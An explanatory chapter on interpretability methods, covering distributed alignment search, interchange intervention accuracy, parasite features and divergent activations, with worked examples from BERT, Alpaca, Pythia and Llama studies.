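No swap of whole nodes gives the predicted answer, because spare income lies along a diagonal direction, (0.8, 0.6). Its value is 0.8 × 1,140 + 0.6 × 1,480 = 1,800 on the base and 2,100 on the source. Moving the base vector by the difference, 300, along this direction adds 240 to $h_1$ and 180 to $h_2$, and leaves the instalment at 500.

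A single pair does not determine the direction, because swapping along the 45-degree diagonal, (0.707, 0.707), also leaves 1,600 here. For a second source with a spare income of 2,000 and an instalment of 500, the causal model predicts 1,500 and an approval. Swapping along (0.8, 0.6) gives that result, but swapping along the diagonal gives 1,468 and a refusal. Training on many pairs rules out directions that work only by coincidence.

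### Relations and the things they relate

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the task of comparing two pairs of objects, using a causal model with one variable for each pair, as in circuit $M$. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while the best alignments with whole neurons reached 73%. In the third layer, DAS reached only 50%, which is chance.

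They then checked whether the directions for "the first pair matches" encoded the relation or just the objects. They trained a second rotation, inside the space the first had found, to find the identity of the first object, and it scored 51%. The network had apparently computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities.

BERT gave the opposite result on the sentence pairs with and without "not". DAS reached 100% IIA in layer 9 for a causal model with two variables, one for negation and one for the relation between the substituted words. But the second rotation could split the space for the word relation into separate representations of the two words, with up to 98% IIA. Copying both words from the source also copies the relation between them, so the first test could not distinguish a stored relation from two stored words, which would be different explanations of BERT's answer.

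The scores in both experiments come from the training pairs. They show that suitable directions exist for those pairs, which is weaker evidence than success on new pairs.

### Choices in setting up a search

The layer and position matter because a network computes a variable at one point and may stop using it later. Searching more places makes it easier to find the variable, but also makes it more likely that one of them will score high by chance. Computing limits can also restrict the search. For BERT, Geiger and colleagues searched only the special token at the start of the input because a rotation covering every token would have been too large.

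Choosing $k$ involves a similar trade-off. If $k$ is too small, the swap misses part of the variable, and if it is too large, the swap carries other information as well. When $k$ equals the full length of the vector, DAS is the same as ordinary patching. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training a separate rotation for each candidate $k$ and keeping the best. This takes a lot of compute for large networks, and choosing by accuracy alone favours the highest-scoring size even if a smaller space would do nearly as well.

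A rotation is a restrictive alignment map. It can find only variables that lie in a linear subspace, but one reason to use it is that it can do little computation of its own. Nonlinear maps can find more variables, but they can also match causal models that the network does not implement. Even with a rotation, combining coordinates from two runs can create a vector that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem.

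The training pairs should make candidate variables predict different outputs. Suppose the base question labels its multiple-choice answers A to D, and the source question labels them W to Z, where the second answer is correct. The patched network should output B if the swapped directions carry the correct answer's position, and X if they carry its label. If both questions used A to D, both variables would predict B. The pairs should also include cases where the output should stay the same, so that training penalizes copying too much from the source.

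Researchers should then score the rotation on pairs they did not train it on, and compare it with a control. One control is a random rotation of the same network. Another is a trained rotation of a network with random weights, which has learned no algorithm. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small random networks. It could when the hidden layers were far larger than the 16-number input, because a large random network has so many directions that some happen to change the output in the required way. The control is therefore more important when a high score comes from a large network.

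### Boundless DAS and the price comparison in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. Running DAS for every possible $k$ was infeasible, so their version, Boundless DAS, learns $k$ along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value comes from the source. The weights fall smoothly from 1 to 0 around a boundary that training adjusts. The fall becomes steeper as training proceeds, until each coordinate is either taken entirely from the source or left unchanged.

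The researchers gave Alpaca a price and told it to say yes only if the price fell between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four causal models that solve the task perfectly and searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers for the variables in those models.

| Variables in the causal model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
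| whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| the above, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| the midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| the two limits, stored as one interval | 72% | about 60% |

The first causal model is the second with one variable removed, so the two are compatible. Both fit well, and the other two do only slightly better than a random rotation. The score of 90% can exceed Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.

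The directions also transferred to new prompts. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for the limits 5.49 and 8.49. When they applied it unchanged to the limits 2.51 and 5.51, IIA stayed at about 95%. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered IIA only to 83%. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, IIA was still 71%, which suggests that the model makes the same comparisons even when its answer is wrong.

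The transfer tests were essential for interpreting the control. In a randomly initialized network of the same design, Boundless DAS found directions with an IIA as high as 69%, about the score from always giving the more common answer. The researchers could even find directions that pushed the network towards "dog" and "give". But IIA in the random network fell to 0% on every transfer test.

Each variable took up 5% to 10% of the rotated coordinates, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. One direction is enough to separate two values, so spaces of that size may have held more information than the variable's yes-or-no value.

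### Comparing candidate units on a benchmark

Unlike DAS, several methods divide activations into units without using a causal model. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares these methods with DAS on the same variables.

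For units learned without a causal model, and for the plain coordinates of the activation vector, they trained a mask to select which ones to swap, again by maximizing IIA. As a baseline, they swapped the whole vector. They used only inputs that the model answered correctly. The table gives the IIA for Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Units swapped | Position of the correct choice | Label of the correct choice | Continent of a city |
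|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 75 (85) |
| plain coordinates | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 66 (71) |
| principal components | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 63 (70) |
| sparse autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 64 (72) |
| whole vector | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 48 (62) |

Swapping the whole vector reaches 100% in the best layer for the label of the correct choice. That variable is the output itself, so copying the whole vector from a late enough layer copies the answer. The continent is a better test because changing it should leave the city's other properties, such as its country, the same. Half of the prompts ask about the continent and half about another property of the same city. Copying the whole vector changes all of these properties.

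DAS usually performs best, which is expected because it is the only method that uses the causal model to build its units. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoder features do no better overall than plain coordinates. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", but most of them are coordinates of the residual stream, so the result is little evidence about the MLP neurons that Cammarata studied. The result also covers only variables that researchers had already specified. A sparse autoencoder might still reveal variables that nobody has thought of, which DAS cannot do.

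In a later round of the benchmark, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear functions.

### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to work out which month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Moving six steps around a circle of twelve months had seemed the likelier method, because language models represent months in a circle and small transformers trained on modular arithmetic compute with circular representations.

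They trained DAS separately for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month, at the last token of the prompt and after every attention and MLP layer. They tried up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and plain sums. Just before the MLP of layer 18, the starting month and the number to add both had an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and the IIA for the resulting month soon reached 100%. Weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6+8=" showed a similar pattern, so the model seems to combine the two inputs in layer 18.

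This still fits both methods, since a space that carries 14 would pass a test for February. To distinguish the methods, the researchers patched between tasks. When they copied the activations for "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", and it was about as accurate on such patches as it normally is on months. When they instead copied activations from month questions into unrelated sums, Llama output the expected total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never output a month. Totals of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September.

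The patches also showed that Llama sometimes adds correctly but then fails to convert the total to a month. For questions it answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", patching into a sum produced the correct total (here 30) in 63% of cases.

The researchers then looked for the neurons that write into the space DAS had found. They picked the 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 (about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons) whose output vectors lay most fully within the space for plain sums. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

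Each of these neurons responds to the total with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. One with a period of 2 responds to odd totals, and several with a period of 10 together encode the last digit. The model thus represents a total of 14 as a combination of facts such as "even" and "ends in 4", which may help explain why Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of a carry-the-one variable in the same model. The individual neurons are interpretable, as Cammarata would expect, but no single neuron encodes the total. The study covers one model and does not explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

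### The hypothesis has to come from the researcher

DAS learns where a network stores a variable, but researchers must first specify the variable and how it affects the output, because DAS needs this causal model to define its training target. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search does not prove that a network lacks structure, because the network may store the variable in a highly nonlinear way, or nobody may have thought of the right causal model.

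A successful search can also find a variable that is less detailed than the one the network holds. In the study of months, the variable "resulting month" scored 100% just after the addition, although the network was still holding a total that could be 2, 14 or 26. In causal abstraction terms, the variable merges these totals into "February" and is correct at that level of detail. But anyone who had stopped there could reasonably have concluded that Llama moves around the circle of months. The researchers found otherwise because they had a second hypothesis, which they tested by patching into plain sums.

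## Alignments that pass the test without describing the network's mechanism

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is used to test whether a network reaches its output through the variables of a causal model. The test relies on an alignment map, which puts the activations into new coordinates before the swap and converts them back afterwards. A flexible map can carry out steps that the network never performs, so a high IIA could be due to the map rather than the network.

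### A map that supplies the missing step

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which this is easy to follow. It takes the same four bits as circuit $M$, which compares the first two bits, compares the last two, and then compares the results. The new circuit has two inner gates:

$$D_1 = \text{XNOR}(a_1,a_2), \qquad D_2 = \text{XNOR}\big(\text{XNOR}(a_1,a_2),\ \text{XNOR}(a_3,a_4)\big).$$

$D_2$ computes the whole answer from the four inputs in a single step, and the circuit outputs it. $D_1$ feeds into nothing, so copying its value from a source run never changes the output. $M$ correctly predicts the patched output for only half of the 256 pairs of inputs.

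We can also describe the same two gates by $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = \text{XNOR}(D_1, D_2)$. This map is invertible, because $D_2 = \text{XNOR}(B_1, B_2)$, and on ordinary inputs $B_2$ is 1 exactly when the last two bits match. With 0000 as the base, both $B_1$ and $B_2$ are 1. With 1000 as the source, $B_1$ is 0. Putting the source's $B_1$ into the base gives the pair (0, 1), which translates back to $D_2 = \text{XNOR}(0,1) = 0$. The circuit outputs 0, as $M$ predicts. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so $M$ now scores 100%.

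Unlike $M$, the circuit still never compares the two results. The map makes that comparison when it translates $B_1$ and $B_2$ back into $D_2$. A rotation, the kind of map that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns, could not have done this, because the same change in $D_1$ would have to raise $D_2$ on some base inputs and lower it on others.

### Any causal model fits almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. If researchers may use any invertible map, they can align any causal model with any network, provided that five conditions hold:

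- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- Starting from any layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is big enough to give each variable its own neuron, in layers that follow the causal order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
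- The network gives the same answers as the causal model on ordinary inputs.

These conditions are fairly mild. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly meets the second one. In a small trained network, the researchers compared the activations for 1.28 million inputs and found no two alike. The third condition can fail in a language model whose last layer is so narrow relative to its vocabulary that some tokens can never be the model's top prediction, but this seems to be rare in practice.

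The hand-built network that we tested against $M$ and $M'$ does not meet the second condition. All its hidden units are zero on both 0000 and 1100, which is why no alignment could rescue $M'$. But it takes very little to remove this protection. Suppose we add a fifth unit to the first hidden layer that records which of the sixteen inputs arrived, as a number from 0 to 15, and has no effect on anything later. The network behaves exactly as before, and the idea of the proof now gives $M'$ a perfect score:

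1. Give each ordinary activation vector new coordinates, every one of which identifies the input by itself. The input 0000 becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and 1010, which is number ten, becomes (10, 10, 10, 10, 10). Any coordinate can now stand for any variable, since the input determines the variable's value.
2. Swap the coordinate that stands for the first gate of $M'$. With 0000 as the base and 1010 as the source, the result is (10, 0, 0, 0, 0). No input produces this combination, so the map is still free to translate it into any activation vector that is not already taken.
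3. Choose a vector that makes the network give the answer $M'$ predicts. Here $M'$ predicts 1, and the network answers 1 when its first four units are zero, so the map can use (0, 0, 0, 0, 16). For a swap where $M'$ predicts 0, it can use (1, 0, 0, 0, 17).

The fifth unit keeps all these vectors different, so the map stays invertible. $M'$ now agrees with the network on all 256 pairs, up from 128. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Inputs and swaps can produce only countably many combinations, while uncountably many activation vectors lead to each output, so there is always an unused vector to assign.

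Such a map is a lookup table that stores the causal model's prediction for every swap. The network's later layers only convert the stored prediction into an output.

### Maps that training finds in practice

The theorem shows that these maps exist, but not that training would find one. To test this, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network, which can learn complicated nonlinear maps. They trained it in the usual way and scored it on held-out interventions.

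The first experiments used small networks, with 16 units per layer, on the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With a rotation, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With the nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed the differences between layers that had seemed to show where the network stores its variables. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even in untrained networks with random weights.

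The researchers then tested indirect object identification, the task of continuing "Mary gave a drink to" with the other person's name. Their causal model had one variable, which records whether the sentence names the giver first or second. They tested it on four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Before training, all four gave a perfect IIA with the nonlinear map. After training, only the two larger models could do the task. The researchers could also align the causal model with the two smaller language models, though less accurately than before training. They suspect that the activations of small models bunch together late in training, which would make it harder for the map to separate inputs.

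They also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most complex map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including the start. The IIA of a rotation rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

The theorem doesn't predict these results, because models that cannot do the task violate its fifth condition. The results are possible because nearly every test combines activations from two different sentences. The map determines the combined activation, which can produce the right answer whether or not the network would have computed it.

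One causal model for the object task was harder to fit. It stored the first object itself, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 examples reached over 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1.28 million could not exceed 55% even on its training examples. Geiger and colleagues argue that the difficulty of learning such maps shows how contrived they are. That is fair for this causal model, but the maps for the other causal models were learnable.

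A failed search also doesn't prove that no good map exists. The researchers found none in one of five separately trained versions of the largest Pythia model, although that version had learned the task. They attribute the failure to the training of the map, which often made no progress for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly.

### Several causal models that pass at once

If many causal models can fit the same network, passing the test does not single out any of them. Méloux and colleagues made this point in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of that paper, several algorithms can align with the same network, and a single algorithm can align with several subspaces of it.

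Having several alignments pass the test is sometimes harmless. Causal models at different levels of detail can all be correct, as with bubble sort. The same variable can also pass in several places because a transformer's residual stream carries it from the layer that computes it to the layer that uses it. Multiple passing alignments become a problem when accepting one causal model should mean rejecting another.

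Sutter and colleagues tested such a pair in networks whose mechanism they had fixed in advance. Each input has three pairs of objects. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ record whether the first, second and third pairs match. The task is to compute either side of

$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) = q \wedge (p \vee r),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The formula on the left has the intermediate variables $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$, and the one on the right has $q$ and $p \vee r$. Neither set of variables determines the other. For example, if only the first two pairs match, or only the last two, then $q$ and $p \vee r$ are the same in both cases but $p \wedge q$ is not.

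The researchers used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the left-hand formula and another follow the right-hand one. They then tested both formulas on both networks.

| Formula the network was trained to follow | Formula tested | IIA with a rotation | IIA with a nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 100% | about 100% |
| left | right | about 75% | about 100% |
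| right | right | 100% | 100% |
| right | left | about 65% | 100% |

Using rotations identified the correct formula both times, while using the nonlinear map did not distinguish the formulas. This is good evidence for restricting the map, although training had placed the variables in separate groups of units, where they would be easy to find with a rotation. The experiment also suggests a routine check for a favoured causal model, which is to write down a rival that solves the same task, search for it with the same kind of map, and see whether it scores noticeably worse.

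### Which maps to allow

Restricting maps to rotations relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which may be false for the variable in question. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store each symbol in a sequence as the direction of a vector and the symbol's position as the vector's length, so no linear map can separate the symbols. They knew of no variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model.

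Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Simple maps may miss variables that the network uses, while complex maps can find variables that it doesn't use, and there is no principled way to trade off accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, the classifiers that read variables from activations, and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding on the tradeoff case by case.

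Running the same search on a network with random weights is still a useful control, and it is more informative when the test uses new kinds of input. In the Pythia experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When the test set used entirely different names, the nonlinear map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the map remained perfect and the rotation's IIA remained fairly high. The map for the random model apparently depended on the names in its training set, which is consistent with the failed transfer tests on a random network in Wu and colleagues' price study.

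This result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on unseen inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

Geiger and colleagues give generalization a larger role. They connect the theorem to an old dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. The usual response was to require the object's parts to have the right causal relations. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if any mapping between object and computation is allowed.

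They accept the conclusion. Even a contrived map lets a researcher control the network exactly as the causal model predicts, and they are willing to call that implementation. But they deny that every implementation explains something. People who ask how a system works usually want to know what it will do on inputs they have not tried, or after further training. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do, and we explain this by saying that the child follows $M$. We then expect the child to make the same judgment with arrows in place of faces. A causal model supports such a prediction only if new inputs reach its variables through the system's own processing, and a lookup table gives no reason to expect that they will.

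One study used only linear maps to locate the variables for judging whether a price lies between two limits. These variables helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on variants of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

On this view, the right restriction depends on what the explanation is for and may differ between kinds of network. This is reasonable, but it doesn't give researchers a rule for choosing one before they run the test.

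### An inert direction joined to a dormant one

Rotations cannot act as lookup tables, but they can still combine directions that the network keeps separate. Makelov and colleagues described a case of this in 2024, which they called an interpretability illusion. Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarize it in *Parasite Features* (2026) using two orthogonal directions, one inert and one dormant. The inert direction takes different values on different inputs, but it doesn't affect later layers. The dormant direction doesn't distinguish the inputs, but moving the activations along it would change the output.

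Swapping either the inert or the dormant direction alone does not change the output, because later layers ignore the first and the second has the same value in source and base. Swapping along a diagonal between them turns part of the source-base difference in the inert direction into movement along the dormant one, so the output changes as if the network had stored the variable along the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues considered such a result unfaithful because it uses the network's null space, the set of directions that later layers ignore.

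Wu and colleagues replied that using the null space is not in itself a fault, since the direction of a real variable may lie partly in it. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. For example, in the small loan network that we used to illustrate DAS, the output node computes $1.4h_1 - 0.2h_2$, so it ignores movement along (0.14, 0.99). Spare income lies along (0.8, 0.6), at 45 degrees to that ignored direction, yet swapping along (0.8, 0.6) is the correct way to change spare income without changing the instalment.

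In the loan network, the part of the swap that affects the output lies along (0.99, −0.14), and ordinary applicants routinely differ along that direction, but in the illusion, ordinary inputs do not differ along the corresponding direction. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can split a learned direction into the part that later layers ignore and the part that affects the output, then check whether ordinary inputs vary along the second part. This check doesn't settle the whole dispute, because the two sides also disagree about what should count as a cause.

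### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen without a dormant direction. A parasite feature combines one direction that separates inputs by some property with another that steers the output by an unrelated property. The network may use both directions, but for different purposes.

One example is a causal model in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. It predicts "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". No competent model of English chooses verbs this way. Suppose a language model chooses a plural verb when one of its activations is above zero, and this activation is −1 for both "man" and "woman", which are singular. Now suppose we add a neuron that is −3 for masculine subjects and 3 for feminine ones, and give it no outgoing connections.

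With gender listed first, the man's activations are (−3, −1) and the woman's are (3, −1). A swap along the 45-degree diagonal adds to the base the part of the difference between source and base that lies along that diagonal. With the man as the base and the woman as the source, the difference is (6, 0) and its diagonal part is (3, 3), so the swap gives (0, 2) and the model outputs "are". With the roles reversed, the swap gives (0, −4) and the model outputs "is". Gender now seems to control the verb, although the added neuron has no effect on anything.

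Real models have no such neuron, but they do have directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects. They also offer the map more freedom if it can be any invertible linear map and not just a rotation. When a rotation swaps one coordinate, it measures the difference between source and base along a direction and moves the base along that same direction. A general linear map can measure along one direction, $r$, and move along another, $w$:

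$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w.$$

The paper proves that a linear map can produce a parasite feature under three conditions. There must be a steering direction, along which a large enough movement one way always gives one output and a large enough movement the other way always gives the other. There must be a separating direction, along which the two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of a gap. Finally, the groups must be compact enough. Let $c$ be the distance that the swap moves the base along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the separating direction. The proof needs a value of $c$ with

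$$\frac{\text{longest distance a base may have to travel}}{\text{gap between the groups}} < c < \frac{\text{shortest distance from a base to a threshold}}{\text{spread within a group}}.$$

A source from the other group always changes the output as predicted if $c$ is above the lower limit, and a source from the same group never changes it if $c$ is below the upper limit. The two directions must not be parallel, but the conditions don't require the network to connect them. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

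To see whether this happens in trained models, the researchers used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to two of the coordinates, including the one swapped in the intervention. In Pythia-1B, intervening with this map gave the subject's gender strong control over the verb. A plain rotation had a weaker and less consistent effect.

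They did the same with film and restaurant reviews. Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and had to name the sentiment. The researchers trained the map to treat entertainment as positive and food as negative, whatever the adjectives. On test sentences, swapping in the other topic made the predicted label 37 times more likely relative to the other label, on average. None of the nouns or adjectives in the test sentences had appeared in training. Testing on new words, which exposed the random Pythia model, would therefore have missed this spurious alignment, because the model separates food from entertainment even for new words and the map can exploit that.

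These two causal models wouldn't mislead anyone, because they make wrong predictions even without an intervention. Pythia outputs "is" after "The woman next to the counter", so comparing their predictions with its ordinary outputs would reveal the error. A parasite feature can mislead researchers when the causal model also predicts the ordinary outputs correctly.

### The carry in two-digit addition

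Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a case of this in work on addition. Mueller and colleagues had proposed that a language model might add two-digit numbers as people do on paper, with a variable for whether to carry a one into the tens column. Since 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, copying the variable from the second sum into the first should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations, although the model gets over 99% of such sums right.

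With the slightly more flexible map, the researchers found it, and swaps at layer 20 changed the answer by ten with high accuracy. This might have been a real discovery, since a variable may not fit a rotation, so they ran three more checks.

They first removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found and let the model finish its calculation. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The model therefore hardly needs the subspace, although swaps inside it control the answer. They acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive, because other components can compensate for a loss. The result fits what Feucht and colleagues found in the same model, where plain sums seem to form in layer 18, so the model might no longer need a carry by layer 20.

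Next, they mapped how the answer changed as they moved the activations of randomly chosen sums to points all over the two-dimensional subspace. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but all of them lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by ten along the perpendicular diagonal. The gender feature in Pythia showed the same pattern. For comparison, the researchers mapped a variable that Pythia does use, whether the subject is singular or plural, which determines the form of the verb. Singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs.

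The last check used deliberately absurd hypotheses. The researchers kept everything else the same but trained the map so that the carry would change the answer by an amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10. No method of addition works like this, yet every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Since the search can make the carry worth 7 as easily as 10, its success with 10 is very little evidence that the model treats the carry as 10.

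This check seems the most persuasive of the three, because it doesn't rely on the network failing to compensate or on a judgement about geometry. It is also easy to apply elsewhere. Before accepting a causal model, a researcher can replace its variable's function with one the network could not plausibly be performing, then repeat the search.

The term "parasite" requires the two directions to be causally unrelated, but the paper doesn't define that in general. It suggests two signs: the properties have nothing to do with each other, or moving along one direction doesn't affect how the network responds to the other. Gender and verb number clearly show the first sign. A carry and a change of ten don't, because they are related in ordinary arithmetic, so the case against the carry depends on the three checks. Those checks are evidence only against this subspace, and Llama may still compute a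 carry and store it in a form that no linear map can find.

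## Patched activations that the network would not produce by itself

The lookup table in the proof by Sutter and colleagues sent swapped activations to vectors that no ordinary input produces. Ordinary patching can also create such vectors, because it can combine values that are each common but may never occur together. The network's response can then depend on computation that it never performs on ordinary inputs. If so, correctly predicting the response is weak evidence of how the network normally works.

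### How a swap leaves the natural distribution

Suppose a layer has two activations, and every ordinary input puts them on a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin. The base run gives $(0, r)$ and the source run gives $(r, 0)$. Copying the first activation from the source run into the base run gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% too far. Copying the second activation instead gives $(0, 0)$, the centre. Both points are off the circle, so no ordinary input produces them.

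This example comes from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and three colleagues at Stanford. They call a patched activation divergent if it lies outside the natural distribution, the activations that ordinary inputs produce. They also prove that swapping coordinates between activations in a set is guaranteed to stay within the set only if it contains every combination of its coordinates' values. If such a set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can rotate the axes, but a circular set isn't a box under any rotation, so swaps can still produce activations outside it.

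Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three methods and found that all three produced divergent activations. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and the third is Boundless DAS on the price task. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must travel to form the other. As a baseline, they subtracted the distance between two sets of natural activations.

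Reconstructing an activation with a sparse autoencoder changes it even when researchers edit nothing. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared reconstructions with real activations using the Fréchet distance, which depends on the average and spread of each set. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance was 1.99 between reconstructions and real activations, and 0.22 between two sets of real activations.

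### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that a researcher wants to describe. The activation may have moved in a direction that has no effect on later layers. Later layers may also depend only on whether a value is positive. If that value is usually 1 for low prices and 3 for high ones, putting a 1 into a run with a high price creates an unnatural combination but changes nothing downstream.

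Divergence is pernicious if the output after the patch depends on a mechanism that the network does not use on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues give a small example in which the sign of $y$ determines the answer:

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4.$$

On ordinary inputs, $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so the two cancel. The base is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives $y = 1$, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the source into the base produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$. Because this matches the source's output, the usual measure would attribute 100% of the effect to $h_2$, although $h_1$ and $h_2$ together never affect the output on ordinary inputs. Such exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, according to the paper itself.

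A patch can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on ordinary inputs. In another of their examples, a network answers A if any of three units is active. Two of the units recognize ordinary A inputs. The third computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is zero for all four ordinary activation vectors:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

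The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers A, as a researcher would expect, but only because the third unit has a value of 0.5. The two units that normally recognize A are both zero.

Moving the patched vector to the nearest mixture of the two A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), turns the third unit off, and the network stops answering A. The paper takes this as confirmation that the divergence caused the original effect. But the mixture is the average of two natural A vectors, and the network still doesn't answer A when given it, so a point between natural activations is not always natural itself.

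Some effects appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, which becomes more likely as a separate context value rises. After the patch, the network answers A if the context value is below 0.75 and C if it is above. On the example's ordinary inputs, the unpatched network answers C only if the context value exceeds 1.25. Someone who tested the patch only at low context values would miss this effect, which the paper calls a dormant behavioural change.

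How much divergence matters depends on the claim. In slides for the same paper, the researchers contrast finding "a computational pathway that does X" with finding "the computational pathway that does X". The third unit supports the first claim because it can produce the answer A, but it doesn't support the second because the network never uses it on ordinary inputs. Similarly, adding 1 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$ doesn't change $h_1 - h_2$, so it harms a claim about the two separate terms but not a claim about their difference.

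### Training the swap to produce natural activations

Grant and colleagues suggest adding a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss to DAS training. Grant had introduced it in *Model Alignment Search* (2025) for comparing two networks when researchers cannot intervene on one of them (a brain, for example).

The causal model specifies what value each variable should have after a swap. The researcher finds ordinary inputs with those values and averages their activations to get a target, $h_{CL}$. If $\hat{h}$ is the patched activation, the penalty is

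$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\,\lVert h_{CL} \rVert}.$$

The first term is lower when the two vectors are closer together, and the second is lower when they point in similar directions. Training adds $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}$ to the usual DAS loss, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty.

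On the price task, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The dataset rarely contained an input with the required values, so the researchers generated one for each swap.

They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the learned directions, using a small network that sorts artificial activation vectors into ten classes. Training with this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on those classes.

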